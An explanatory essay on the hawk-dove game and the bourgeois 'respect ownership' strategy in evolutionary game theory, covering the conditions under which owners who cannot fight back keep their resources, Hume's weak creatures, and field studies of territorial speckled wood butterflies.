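# The bourgeois strategy and whether respect for ownership can protect owners who cannot fight back

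## The hawk-dove game and why respect for ownership can be stable

In evolutionary game theory, the bourgeois strategy is a rule for settling disputes over a resource that only one individual can have: fight for it if you hold it, and give way if somebody else does. Biologists developed the rule in the 1970s to explain why intruders often leave an occupied territory without a serious fight. The proof that respect for ownership can last depends on the intruder having something to fear from the owner, so it may not apply to owners who pose little threat, such as a small state beside a large one or human beings beside far more capable AI systems.

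Males of the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio zelicaon* in California wait on hilltops, where virgin females go to mate. There are more males than hilltops. When a strange male arrives at an occupied hilltop, the occupant challenges it and the newcomer leaves without a long contest. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) report that a biologist, Gilbert, confused the roles of occupant and newcomer by letting two males use the same hilltop on alternate days and keeping each in the dark in between. After two weeks Gilbert released both there on the same day, and they fought at length and did physical damage before one withdrew. This is weak evidence, because it involved a single pair of butterflies and Maynard Smith and Parker heard about it privately from Gilbert. Still, it fits the idea that the males had avoided long fights because one was there first and both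 could tell which.

Biologists call the advantage of arriving first the prior-residence effect. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) collects reports of it in animals from sea urchins to mammals. When the ornithologist Krebs removed a territory-holding male great tit from a wood, another male moved in from outside, where breeding goes less well. It is puzzling that the newcomer had not fought for a place in the wood before. Maynard Smith and Parker mention several possible reasons, but do not choose among them. The resident may have come first, been larger or older, or outranked the newcomer in the winter flock.

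### From limited war to a stable strategy

Biologists had long been puzzled that male animals often hold back in fights over mates or territory, since the winner passes on more of its genes. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) describes males of many snake species that wrestle without using their fangs, and Arabian oryx whose horns point so far backward that two males must kneel to fight with them. The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price thought this could not be enough, because selection for the good of a group is effective only in rather special circumstances, so restraint had to benefit the individual that showed it.

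The idea came from George Price, who was not primarily a biologist but knew the Cold War literature on deterrence well. In 1968 Price sent the journal *Nature* a manuscript on animal combat (Leimar and McNamara 2023, *Game theory in biology*). John Maynard Smith refereed it and admired it, but found it far too long for the journal. He then worked out a formal definition of a stable strategy during three months in Chicago (Sigmund 2005, *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*). When he was writing up the work, he looked for something of Price's to cite and found that Price had never published the idea, and the two wrote the 1973 paper together.

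Maynard Smith and Price simulated five ways of fighting on a computer, with 2,000 contests for each pairing. An animal gained 60 points for a win and lost 100 for a serious injury. In a population of "hawks", which always fought dangerously, a hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest, while a "mouse", which fled at the first dangerous blow, averaged 19.5. Unlimited aggression therefore could not last. They concluded that the stable strategy was to fight conventionally and hit back hard if the opponent turned dangerous. Others soon disputed that result, but the definition of stability became the basis of the field.

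An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once everyone in the population uses it. Write E(I, J) for the average payoff to an individual that plays I against an opponent that plays J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two things holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, almost everyone's opponent plays I, so the first comparison normally decides whether J can spread. The second matters when mutants do exactly as well as residents against residents. Mutants can then become more common by chance until they start to meet one another, and the outcome depends on whether residents or mutants do better against mutants. As Maynard Smith and Parker stress, a strategy is stable only relative to a list of alternatives, and someone may think of one that is not on the list.

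### The payoffs of the hawk-dove game

The hawk-dove game is simpler than the 1973 simulation, although writers often mistake one for the other. Maynard Smith and Parker set it out as follows. Two individuals contest one resource. A hawk escalates, and continues until it suffers an injury or its opponent retreats. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. Winning is worth V and losing an escalated fight costs C, both in units of Darwinian fitness, which is to say expected offspring. The payoffs to the individual on the left, with the figures for V = 4 and C = 10 in brackets, are:

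| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 (−3) | V (4) |
| **Dove** | 0 (0) | V/2 (2) |

Two hawks fight, and since they are equally strong, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, which averages −3. A hawk that meets a dove takes the resource unopposed. Two doves display instead of fighting and lose nothing by it, and each wins the resource half the time.

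With these numbers neither pure strategy is stable. A rare hawk spreads among doves because it gets 4 at every meeting while they average 2, and a rare dove spreads among hawks because it gets 0 while they average −3. If opponents play hawk with probability p, a hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p) and a dove earns 2(1 − p), which are equal only when p = 0.4. In general the equilibrium probability is V/C, so animals fight less often as injury gets worse relative to the prize. The population may consist of individuals that each escalate 40 per cent of the time, or of 40 per cent permanent hawks and 60 per cent permanent doves. The average payoff is 1.2 either way.

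That is a poor result for everybody. Each contest gives a prize of 4 to one of two contestants, so without any fighting they would average 2 each. Two hawks meet in 16 per cent of contests (0.4 × 0.4), and one of them loses 10, an average loss of 0.8 per contestant per contest. Selection still holds the population at this point, as long as contestants cannot tell their situations apart.

### Bourgeois players

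Now suppose that one contestant owns the resource, the other is an intruder, and both know which is which, so each can make its behaviour depend on its role. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, defines the bourgeois strategy as "If owner, Hawk; if intruder, Dove". A single animal following this strategy can show both behaviours within minutes. *The Decision to Fight or Flee* summarises an experiment in which Rillich and colleagues gave submissive male crickets an artificial shelter. After two minutes inside, the crickets were measurably more aggressive, and they often beat aggressive intruders. The effect peaked after fifteen minutes and declined once the experimenters took the shelter away. The experiment shows that possession can readily change an animal's behaviour, but it does not isolate a pure ownership rule, because crickets may simply value a shelter more as they get to know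 it.

Suppose that everyone is bourgeois and that each individual is the owner in half of its contests. Owners then always face opponents that play dove, and intruders always face opponents that play hawk. A rare individual with a different strategy faces the same opponents and fares as follows.

| Rare strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average | Average for any V and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 4 | 0 | 2 | V/2 |
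| Hawk | 4 | −3 | 0.5 | (3V − C)/4 |
| Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 | V/4 |
| Anti-bourgeois | 2 | −3 | −0.5 | (2V − C)/4 |

In a bourgeois population, hawks and doves both do worse than bourgeois players, hawks because they fight owners and doves because they share what they could have kept. The anti-bourgeois player, which gives way as owner and attacks as intruder, makes both mistakes. A mutant that only sometimes departs from the bourgeois rule earns a weighted average of the payoffs in these rows, so it cannot do better than bourgeois. Bourgeois is therefore an ESS, and its average payoff of 2 is the most any population can get from this game, because nobody fights.

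The bourgeois strategy can also displace the mixture of hawk and dove from the previous section. In a population that escalates with probability 0.4 regardless of role, hawk and dove earn the same, so a rare bourgeois mutant earns 1.2 like everyone else. The tie-break in the definition then favours bourgeois, because two bourgeois players average 2 when they meet, whereas a player of the old mixture averages only 0.8 against a bourgeois opponent. The old mixture is therefore no longer stable once contestants can see who the owner is.

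The exact numbers are not critical. A teaching page from the College of the Holy Cross uses the same example with a prize of 50, a loss of 100 for injury, and a small loss for each dove when two display. Members of a bourgeois population then average 25, against 12.5 for a rare hawk and 7.5 for a rare dove.

### An asymmetry that affects nothing

This argument does not assume that the owner is stronger or has more to gain. Maynard Smith and Parker use the term uncorrelated asymmetry for a visible difference between contestants that affects neither fighting ability nor the value of winning. They concede that they can give no real example, because any actual difference probably has some slight effect on one or the other. The idealisation is still useful against the possible objection that owners and intruders differ too little in strength or need to explain why intruders give way so regularly.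 That objection fails if a difference with no effect on either can settle contests.

Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, wrote that this result had interested the two of them most. He called it "apparently paradoxical" and compared it to animals tossing a coin to decide the winner. He suspected that field biologists cited the paper so often because they would like to prove it wrong. Many had worked hard to show that a territory is worth more to its owner than to an intruder. He agreed that it sometimes is, but called this "usually irrelevant" because ownership would settle the contest anyway.

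That reply goes further than the model allows. The model shows that a bare convention could keep the peace, but not that one does so in a given species, where a real difference in strength or need might keep the peace instead. After fifty years of research, Leimar and McNamara think it likely that owners mostly win because they fight better or want the resource more.

### What the intruder has to fear

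The bourgeois strategy is stable only if V is less than C, the cost of injury, and C affects only the intruder's decision. An owner that expects the intruder to play dove gets V by playing hawk and V/2 by playing dove, so it should play hawk whatever the value of C. An intruder that expects the owner to play hawk gets 0 by playing dove and (V − C)/2 by playing hawk, so it does better to play dove only if C exceeds V.

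If the prize V rises to 12 while C stays at 10, an intruder that fights gains 1 on average. A hawk in a bourgeois population then averages 6.5 against the residents' 6, and respect for ownership gives way to general fighting. When V equals C, an intruder gains nothing on average whether it fights or retreats, so selection does not remove hawks and there is no ESS, as lecture notes from the University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) explain.

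Respect for ownership can also be stable when contestants lose time rather than risk injury. Maynard Smith and Parker recount that Maynard Smith had already shown this in 1974 for the "war of attrition", a contest in which whoever persists longer wins and both sides lose more the longer it lasts. Respect is stable in this game if intruders leave immediately and owners are ready to lose more than V before giving up. An intruder could outlast such an owner only by losing more than the prize is worth.

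In either game, the fighting that deters intruders almost never happens. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, call what an animal does when it fights its "reserve strategy", and observe that animals do not normally use it once their population has settled on a convention. The convention holds only if the reserve strategy would do enough damage. Peace in a population is therefore weak evidence that its members are harmless, or that they respect one another for any reason besides fear.

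An owner may not carry out the threat to fight. If an intruder attacks, the owner expects −3 from fighting back but would get 0 by leaving. The hawk-dove game avoids this problem because each side chooses without knowing what the other will do, and an owner that plays hawk gains whenever the intruder plays dove. In *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, Berger and De Silva (2021) analysed a version in which the owner chooses second, after the challenger has already taken the resource. Fighting back then only adds to the owner's loss, and the only evolutionarily stable outcome is that challengers take and owners yield. Respect became likely again when challengers could give up a small part of their payoff to learn how an owner had reacted the last time, because owners then had a reputation to maintain. So even between equals, V < C is enough to make respect for ownership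 stable only where owners are already committed to fighting, or where a record of having fought benefits them later.

### The mirror-image convention

The proof still holds if the words "owner" and "intruder" are swapped. In an anti-bourgeois population, owners always leave and intruders always move in, so nobody fights and everyone averages 2. A rare hawk gets 0.5, a rare dove gets 1, and a rare bourgeois player, which defends what others expect it to surrender, gets −0.5. In this game anti-bourgeois is an ESS exactly when bourgeois is, and Kokko and colleagues point out that this is because the roles are arbitrary labels. Animals could avoid fights just as well by a rule that whoever is facing the sun gives way.

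If the two conventions met in one population, the more common one would win, because with these payoffs each does better than the other once more than half the population follows it. The outcome therefore depends on which convention is more common at the start, and nothing in the model makes that more likely to be one than the other. The model explains why some peaceful convention exists, but not why it favours owners. Since intruders that always win are hardly ever seen in nature, something outside the simple game must favour respect for ownership.

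### Equal strength and changing places

The model assumes that each individual is sometimes an owner and sometimes an intruder. In a bourgeois population, owners get 4 per contest and intruders get nothing, so the average payoff is 2. Maynard Smith and Parker assumed that the genes behind an animal's strategy are independent of those that make it likely to be an owner, so that animals with each strategy occupy both roles.

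With V and C fixed, an animal that was always the intruder would still do better to retreat, because 0 is more than −3. But Grafen (1987) showed in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that C is not fixed. An animal that loses a fight loses the offspring it would otherwise have had later, so an intruder is careful partly because it may own a territory in the future. If it cannot breed without a territory and will hardly ever get one by waiting, its C is close to zero, however badly the fight might injure it, and it has no reason to respect owners.

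The other assumption is that the contestants are equally strong. Maynard Smith and Price gave their simulated animals identical fighting ability, and Maynard Smith's 1982 chapter also begins by assuming that ownership does not change the chance of winning. In the worked example, an intruder stays away because fighting the owner has an expected payoff of −3, based on an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10. An intruder certain to beat the owner would gain 4 whether the owner fought or fled.

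## The stability condition when the owner is the weaker fighter

In 1751 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, imagined rational creatures living among human beings but so weak in body and mind that they could not resist them. However badly people provoked the creatures, they could never make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought that the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat them gently, but that justice would not apply to them. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote. They could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever people wanted.

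The case is part of Hume's argument that justice exists only because it is useful. He also imagined a world of unlimited plenty, a world in which everybody cares for strangers as for themselves, and a society on the point of starvation. He thought rules of property would lapse in all three because they would serve no purpose. Such rules would also serve no purpose for the strong who live among the weak creatures, because the strong suffer "no inconvenience" from using their power. Hume believed animals were plainly in the position of the weak creatures. He added that Europeans in America had been tempted to imagine the same about the native peoples, and had thrown off all restraint in dealing with them.

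Thomas Reid (2011), in *Morals*, a modern-English edition of an essay from 1788, objected that this makes right depend on power. He also found it inconsistent with Hume's claim elsewhere that justice is based on its usefulness to ourselves or to others, since just treatment would obviously be very useful to the weak creatures. Hume can leave them out only by counting usefulness to the strong alone. This is a good objection to Hume's view of what the strong owe the weak. But people often take what they have no right to take, so the objection does not settle whether the creatures would keep their possessions. The hawk-dove game is more helpful on that question.

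### How strong the intruder can be

Maynard Smith and Parker analysed contests in which one animal is larger and wins more than half of all escalated fights. Suppose that the owner is the smaller one, and write w for the probability that the intruder wins if both escalate. An intruder that attacks an owner who resists gains V with probability w and loses C with probability 1 − w, so on average it expects

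wV − (1 − w)C.

An intruder that retreats gets 0. Retreating is therefore better only if (1 − w)C is greater than wV, which is the same as

C/V > w/(1 − w).

The right-hand side is the odds of the intruder winning. If the intruder would win nine fights for every one it lost, the condition holds only if the harm from an injury is more than nine times the value of the resource. The owner, however weak, should play hawk as long as intruders retreat.

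| Chance that the intruder wins (w) | Respect for the owner is stable if C/V exceeds | "The stronger takes" is stable if C/V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | no finite value | 0 |

The first row is the familiar result for equal fighters, that C must exceed V. The threshold then rises increasingly fast as w increases. An owner that loses 99 per cent of its fights is only slightly weaker than one that loses 90 per cent, but it must be able to threaten an injury eleven times as severe. In the example with V = 4 and C = 10, intruders respect owners until w reaches about 0.71. At w = 0.9, an attack gains the intruder 2.6 on average, and C would have to exceed 36 to deter it.

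An owner with almost no chance of winning can still be safe if the intruder would be harmed badly enough by losing. If the owner had a 1 per cent chance of killing the intruder, the intruder should stay away as long as it values its life at more than 99 times the resource. Holding little also helps a weak owner, because a small V raises C/V just as a large C does. Neither helps at w = 1, which is the position of Hume's creatures. The intruder never loses, so C drops out and an attack brings V, however small V is.

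In this game the winner of a fight is never hurt, so w = 1 means that the intruder is certain both to win and to come away unharmed. A real owner may wound an intruder before losing, and the intruder would have to take that risk into account as well.

The game also has both sides fight until one is injured, which probably exaggerates what a weak owner can threaten. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a contest fought in rounds, like two rams butting heads. Winning the contest is worth 10, and the loser of each successive round loses 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16. When one side had a 95 per cent chance of winning each round, the stable strategy was to give up after losing the first. If a weak owner behaved like this, a stronger intruder would expect to lose only 0.05 (a 5 per cent chance of losing 1) in a contest for a prize of 10, which is too little to deter it.

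### Why the stronger is more likely to take

Maynard Smith and Parker call a rule "paradoxical" if it gives the resource to the weaker contestant. Their model of unequal fighters has no owners, and the paradoxical rule is that the larger animal gives way to the smaller. Respect for a weaker owner has the same payoffs. It can be stable for the same reason as respect between equals, because even the larger animal risks injury if it breaks the rule.

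The opposite rule, that the stronger animal takes the resource, is called the "common-sense" strategy. A weaker animal that fought a stronger one would expect a payoff of (1 − w)V − wC, so it should give way if C/V exceeds (1 − w)/w, the figure in the last column of the table. At w = 0.9, both sides fight if C/V is below 0.11. Between 0.11 and 9, only the common-sense rule is stable. Above 9, either rule can be stable, so a population that respects weak owners could always have settled on taking from them instead.

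Maynard Smith and Parker thought that where both rules are possible, the common-sense one is more likely to evolve, because a wider range of starting points leads to it. They showed that when one side has more to gain than the other, a population that at first ignores this difference can evolve the common-sense rule but not the paradoxical one.

A worked example gives the same result for strength. Let V = 4, C = 40 and w = 0.9, so that C/V is 10 and respect for the weaker owner is just stable. Suppose every animal starts by escalating one time in ten. Playing dove then yields an average of 1.8 for any animal, while playing hawk yields 3.56 for a strong animal and 0.04 for a weak one. Selection therefore makes the strong animals more aggressive and the weak ones less so, until the strong always get the resource.

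Even if the population starts out respecting weak owners, a small disturbance can end that respect. With the same numbers, weak owners do better to give way once more than about 5 per cent of strong intruders attack, and strong intruders do better to attack once fewer than 83 per cent of weak owners resist. The definition of an ESS requires only that a strategy withstand rare mutants, so it does not measure how small this margin is. Maynard Smith and Parker thought paradoxical rules were unlikely to occur in nature, although they could not rule them out.

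Another model allows for mistakes about size. Half the population is large and half small, and each animal judges whether its opponent is larger, smaller or the same size as itself. It is right two times in three, and it never takes a larger opponent for a smaller one. When large animals always beat small ones, the common-sense rule is stable for C/V between about 0.2 and 18. The paradoxical rule is not stable at any value of C/V, so errors of this kind do not protect an owner that is certain to lose. When large animals win only two fights in three, the paradoxical rule is also stable, for C/V between a little over 2 and 18.

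Mistakes matter because two animals may each think they are the larger and both escalate. Maynard Smith and Parker therefore distinguish between how accurately animals can read a cue and how well it predicts the winner. Rams could settle contests by horn size even if it predicted the winner poorly, as long as both could see whose horns were bigger. This gives ownership an advantage over strength as a way to settle disputes, since it is often easier to tell who was there first than who would win. The advantage is greatest when the contestants are close in strength, and it does little for an owner who is clearly weaker.

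A weak owner might try to look stronger than it is. In the same paper, animals with a mane or crest that exaggerated their size could spread through a population that could not detect the bluff. They did best if they looked large but still avoided fights they would probably lose. Selection then favours animals that can see through the bluff, but not always. Where injury is serious, bluffing can persist even though animals could evolve to detect it, because an animal that sees through a bluff will sometimes fight an equal when others would have backed down.

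### When both ownership and strength are visible

In the models so far, the contestants differ only in strength. *A game model for dominance relations among group-living animals* (Matsumura and Kobayashi, 1998) separates strength from role, meaning owner or intruder. It extends a 1981 model by Peter Hammerstein in which the contestants differ in both relative size and ownership, so an owner may be stronger or weaker than the intruder. Each animal knows its role and how likely it is to win, and its strategy can depend on both.

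With V = 4 and C = 10, a rule that the owner keeps the resource is stable as long as the intruder's chance of winning a fight is below 0.71. A rule that the owner gives way is stable as long as that chance is above 0.29. Either rule is stable between 0.29 and 0.71, so a population can set a cut-off anywhere in that range, respecting owners below it and taking from the weaker owners above it. The cut-off is 0.5 if the population goes by strength alone and 0.71 if it respects ownership as far as possible.

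Matsumura and Kobayashi used this to explain why an ageing animal can keep its rank after it has become moderately weaker than a subordinate. In their model, the subordinate would now win most fights, but the risk of injury still outweighs the prize. If the dominant animal becomes much weaker, it loses its rank. They think a population's history largely determines which of the possible rules it follows.

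They also found that contestants can share. Suppose the resource is divisible and each side displays at first but fights if attacked. An intruder that already gets half has only the other half to gain by attacking, so sharing is stable if wV − (1 − w)C is less than V/2. In the example this holds up to w = 0.86, compared with 0.71 for an owner that insists on keeping everything. A weak owner may therefore be safer if it gives up half. However, sharing is easier to upset, because once a fair number of stronger animals attack, weaker ones do better to give up the whole resource than to fight for their half. Sharing also fails at w = 1, because the intruder gets V by attacking and only V/2 by holding back.

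A weak owner may also need the resource much more than the intruder does. When Matsumura and Kobayashi let V and C differ between the contestants, the condition for respect contained only the intruder's V and C. The owner's need affects whether the owner resists. An owner with one chance in ten of winning will fight rather than give way if the resource is worth more than nine times what the owner would lose by being injured. But if the intruder also has good reason to attack, they will fight and the owner will probably lose.

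Parker and Rubenstein reached a stricter conclusion about the war of attrition, in which the more persistent side wins. They found that when contestants differ both in strength and in how much they value the resource, only one rule is stable, and it weighs the two differences together. Ownership alone can decide the contest only if owners and intruders are otherwise much alike. On this analysis, a clearly weaker owner can expect to keep the resource only if it has much more to gain from it.

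### Owners and intruders that never change places

Unlike the animals in Maynard Smith and Parker's model, Hume's creatures are always owners, and human beings are always the ones who might take from them. As Matsumura and Kobayashi explain, the game theorist Reinhard Selten showed in 1980 that in a game with two distinct roles, a pair of strategies is evolutionarily stable if and only if each is the single best reply to the other, so anyone who acted differently in either role would do worse. Selten also showed that a stable strategy in such a game never involves choosing at random.

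The test treats the two roles separately, so it does not depend on whether today's intruder will be an owner tomorrow. Even if one group always owns and another always intrudes, the condition for stable respect is the same and depends only on the intruder's payoff.

What changes is who benefits from the rule. The following figures are for equal fighters with V = 4 and C = 10.

| Rule | Average if individuals change places | Permanent owner | Permanent intruder |
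|---|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the resource | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| No rule; everybody escalates 40 per cent of the time | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The intruder takes the resource | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Individuals that are sometimes owners and sometimes intruders gain equally whether the rule is that intruders give way or that owners do. Permanent intruders would be better off with no rule than with respect for owners, and best off if owners always gave way.

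In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, the economist Robert Sugden (2019) reconstructs Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* as saying that a rule is a convention only if each person prefers to follow it when everybody else does, and everybody prefers having the rule to having no rule at all. Respect for permanent owners can meet the first condition but fails the second. Permanent intruders hold back only because they would gain nothing by attacking, and they have no other reason to want the rule to last.

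In the basic game, animals don't remember who attacked whom, so an individual that attacks as an intruder will still see intruders retreat when it is the owner. Animals that switch between owning and intruding therefore don't respect owners in order to be respected in turn. Switching roles gives them a reason to want the rule, but it gives them a reason to obey it only if others remember who broke it or if fighting puts their own future as owners at risk. Biologists call the breakdown of respect among intruders without such a future the desperado effect.

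The difference matters more if intruders can act together. An ESS is secure against a single mutant, but intruders that can plan may all change their behaviour at once. With V = 4, C = 40 and w = 0.9 again, respect is stable in the formal sense, because an intruder loses 0.4 on average by attacking an owner who resists. The owner loses 35.6 on average in the same fight, so if all the intruders attacked, owners would soon do better to give way. Each taking would then bring the intruder 4, enough to offset the average loss from ten of the earlier attacks. Permanent intruders would lose nothing by destroying respect for ownership, whereas intruders that expected to own something one day would lose a rule that protected them.

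Within a single species, the roles of owner and intruder are seldom so separate. Argasinski and Rudnicki (2019), in *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state*, model owners and intruders as two subpopulations, with individuals moving between them. Owners' offspring begin life as intruders, search nest sites at random, play the hawk-dove game with any owner they find, and may become owners themselves. Owners and takers of different kinds, like Hume's creatures and human beings, are not connected in this way.

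### Costs that the owner does not impose

So far the only thing an intruder can lose is a fight with the owner. A taker may also lose in other ways. Others may punish it or stop trading with it, the goods may be damaged in the taking, and taking them may need effort. Let K stand for all such outside costs. Maynard Smith and Parker's model has no such term, and what follows is a simple extension of their inequality, not a result of theirs. An intruder that attacks an owner who resists now expects

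wV − (1 − w)C − K,

so respect is stable if K is greater than wV − (1 − w)C. With V = 4 and C = 10, no outside cost is necessary while w is below 0.71. K must exceed 0.5 at w = 0.75 and 2.6 at w = 0.9. At w = 1 the owner's resistance contributes nothing, and the condition becomes

K > V.

If an owner cannot fight back, whether it is an animal, a person or a state, its protection therefore depends on whether a taker would lose more by taking the thing than the thing is worth.

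A taker that is sure to win does better to leave the owner alone if K is greater than V, and to take if K is less than V, whether the owner would fight or run away. A convention between the two of them therefore no longer makes any difference. Other people may still have a convention of punishing takers, which they follow because everybody expects them to. The punishment has to be severe enough to make up for the takers they miss. If they catch one taker in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times V.

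Hume in effect assumed that w is 1 and that K is close to zero. The only check he allowed was compassion, which would protect the creatures only if people's distress at taking something from them outweighed what they gained by taking it. Women did better on his account. He wrote that men acting together had enough force in every country to keep women without property, but that women could commonly win some men over and break up the alliance. Women therefore gained their share of rights without becoming stronger than men.

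In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf argues that a system of justice based on mutual benefit need not exclude people who cannot contribute to it, because others' self-interest might protect them. Sugden explains the idea with a game about a group of workers. In each period one of them, chosen at random, falls sick, and the others decide whether to pay into a collection for him. A worker who refuses to pay for somebody in good standing loses his own good standing, and the others need not support him if he falls sick before he has paid again. The group can also include a few members who can never pay but who are always in good standing under the rule. A worker who refuses to support one of them saves his contribution but risks getting no support when he falls sick himself. If the game is likely to continue and such members are few, he does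 not gain by refusing.

Here K can exceed V even though the person at risk can do nothing to the one who might harm him. Sugden accepts that the rule is stable but denies that it is mutually advantageous, because two self-interested people would never agree to it if only one of them could ever give help. He thinks the workers more likely set up the scheme for themselves first, and then included the others out of humanity, or because it is a small step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Self-interest can keep the rule going once it exists, but the workers could equally well have kept to a rule that left the vulnerable out.

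## Speckled wood butterflies: respected owners or stronger owners

Animals that hold a territory usually win disputes over it, and biologists have two main explanations. Intruders may respect ownership whoever the owner is, which would protect a weak owner as well as a strong one. Or the best fighters may end up holding the territories, in which case a weak owner would keep its territory only until a stronger animal challenged it. Biologists have argued for almost fifty years over which explanation fits the speckled wood (*Pararge aegeria*), a brown butterfly whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor.

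### Davies's experiments in Wytham Woods

Nick Davies studied speckled woods near Oxford for five weeks in the summer of 1976 and published the results in 1978 in a paper whose title included "the resident always wins". He had just finished a doctorate on pied wagtails, which had been too hard to catch for an experiment he wanted to do. In an interview with Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Davies 1978*, he says he did not know Maynard Smith and Parker's paper at the time. He caught the butterflies in a net and marked several hundred through the mesh with felt-tip pens.

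On the first day Davies watched one male for about six hours. As the sun moved, the patch of sunlight travelled 20 or 30 metres across the ground, and the butterfly followed it. He flew up to inspect whatever passed, but did not feed there. If the visitor was another male, the two circled each other for a few seconds, and then the visitor left.

Some biologists then thought butterflies were only spacing themselves out, so Davies first had to show that the visitors wanted the sunspots. He removed owners and kept them in a net. In every case a male came down from the canopy, settled in the empty sunspot and began to defend it. Davies also spent seven and a half hours in an ash tree counting females, and found that males on the ground met more of them than males in the canopy did, although he admits the statistical evidence was not very strong. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) later supported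 him in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*. They let virgin females choose between a resident and a non-resident male in a large enclosure with one sunspot. Residents mated about twice as often, mainly because males usually discovered females flying through the sunspot.

Davies then tested what settled the disputes by releasing the original owner of a sunspot after a newcomer had taken over the empty spot. The newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a few minutes and the original owner had held the place for hours. Davies had expected the opposite. The result is hard to explain by strength alone, because the losers had been successful owners shortly before.

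As a check, he released other captured owners onto sunspots that were still empty, and they quickly took them back. This shows that they still wanted a territory after their time in the net, but because they faced no rivals, it does not show that they could still compete as well as before.

In about five cases, Davies slipped a second male into an occupied sunspot without the owner noticing. When the two males met, their contest was much fiercer than usual. The bourgeois strategy predicts this, since each male had reason to act as the owner, and Gilbert's swallowtails had done the same. Davies gave the number of cases from memory. He also did not record who won, so the fights cannot show whether the stronger male wins when ownership no longer decides the contest.

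Great tits behave differently. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)* (1982), Krebs described removing resident pairs for short periods and releasing them after other pairs had moved in. The original and replacement pairs then fought for longer than neighbours or ordinary intruders did, and the replacements were more likely to win the longer they had held the territory. Davies had expected this of his butterflies too, because an animal that knows a place well has more reason to fight for it. He suggested that sunspots are different because they move, so a male never has time to learn much about one.

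### Challenges to the ownership rule

A male in a sunspot warms up while it waits, and a warm butterfly may fly better. Stutt and Willmer reported in 1998 that resident speckled woods were warmer than intruders. The original owner may have cooled in Davies's net while the newcomer sat in the sun. If so, and if warmth decides contests, the result would be weak evidence about ownership. Davies had not considered this at the time because males in the canopy are also in the sun. That is a reason to doubt that intruders are usually colder, but it does not show that his captives stayed warm.

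In 2004 Kemp and Wiklund, in *Residency effects in animal contests*, reported controlled experiments on speckled woods from two populations. They ruled out body temperature as the explanation for why residents win and rejected the idea that the butterflies use ownership as an arbitrary rule. They proposed that naturally aggressive males accumulate as residents. If some males persist longer than others, they will hold most of the sunspots after enough contests. Owners will then beat most intruders even if no butterfly pays attention to who was there first.

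Davies's central result also failed to hold up in two later studies. According to a review by Takeuchi (2016), *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, both found that an owner that had left its sunspot could take it back from a newcomer. One study was by Kemp and Wiklund. The other, *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (Wickman and Wiklund, 1983), used film to time the contests, which lasted 50 and 85 seconds on average in the first two days and about 10 seconds after a week. A convention of respecting owners does not by itself explain this change.

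Nobody has found a clear physical advantage that explains who wins. In Takeuchi's survey, owners were larger than intruders in seven butterfly species and smaller in one, and studies of several others, including the speckled wood, found no difference. Behaviour seems to matter more. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* (2019) describes contests between speckled woods that had never fought before and had no clear roles as owner and intruder. The more active and exploratory males were more likely to win, while age and body form had little influence. This fits Kemp and Wiklund's proposal, but it does not show how much these behavioural differences matter when one male is already the owner.

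Motivation also changes with experience. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage in which males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests and were more likely to win. An owner can therefore win because it has learned that the place is worth having, even if it is no better at fighting.

Davies now thinks he accepted the arbitrary rule too quickly. He suspects that ownership usually goes with some real difference in fighting ability. But he still thinks intruders in his wood left so quickly because a big fight was not worthwhile. Sunspots often became vacant, and most males from the canopy eventually got one.

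It is unclear what an intruder risks in these contests. Butterflies have no teeth, claws or horns, most of their contests involve no contact, and Takeuchi found that nobody had measured what the butterflies lose in them. Takeuchi thinks the contests may be mistaken courtship. On this view, a male cannot reliably tell the sex of another butterfly in flight, so it chases the other in case it is female, and gives up when that seems too unlikely. Males that have been in a place longer might accept more risk from predators and so chase for longer. If this is right, the butterflies are not playing a hawk-dove game, and their behaviour is poor evidence that fear of injury protects owners.

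Another difficulty is that researchers usually record who wins a fight, while the theory is about who is willing to start one. Kokko and colleagues point out that contests in Kemp and Wiklund's experiments always began immediately, as one would expect if intruders had no respect for ownership but mostly lost to more aggressive owners. Counting only fights can also lead to the opposite mistake, by making respect look much rarer than it is. A study of mouthbrooding cichlid fish left out all cases in which the intruder retreated without a fight, and these made up 95 per cent of the total.

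### Intruders with nothing to lose

Davies compared sunspots to seats on a bus, because everybody got a turn by waiting. Getting a turn matters for respect for ownership because, as Grafen pointed out, C depends on the future offspring that an intruder risks by fighting, which are the most it can lose even if it dies.

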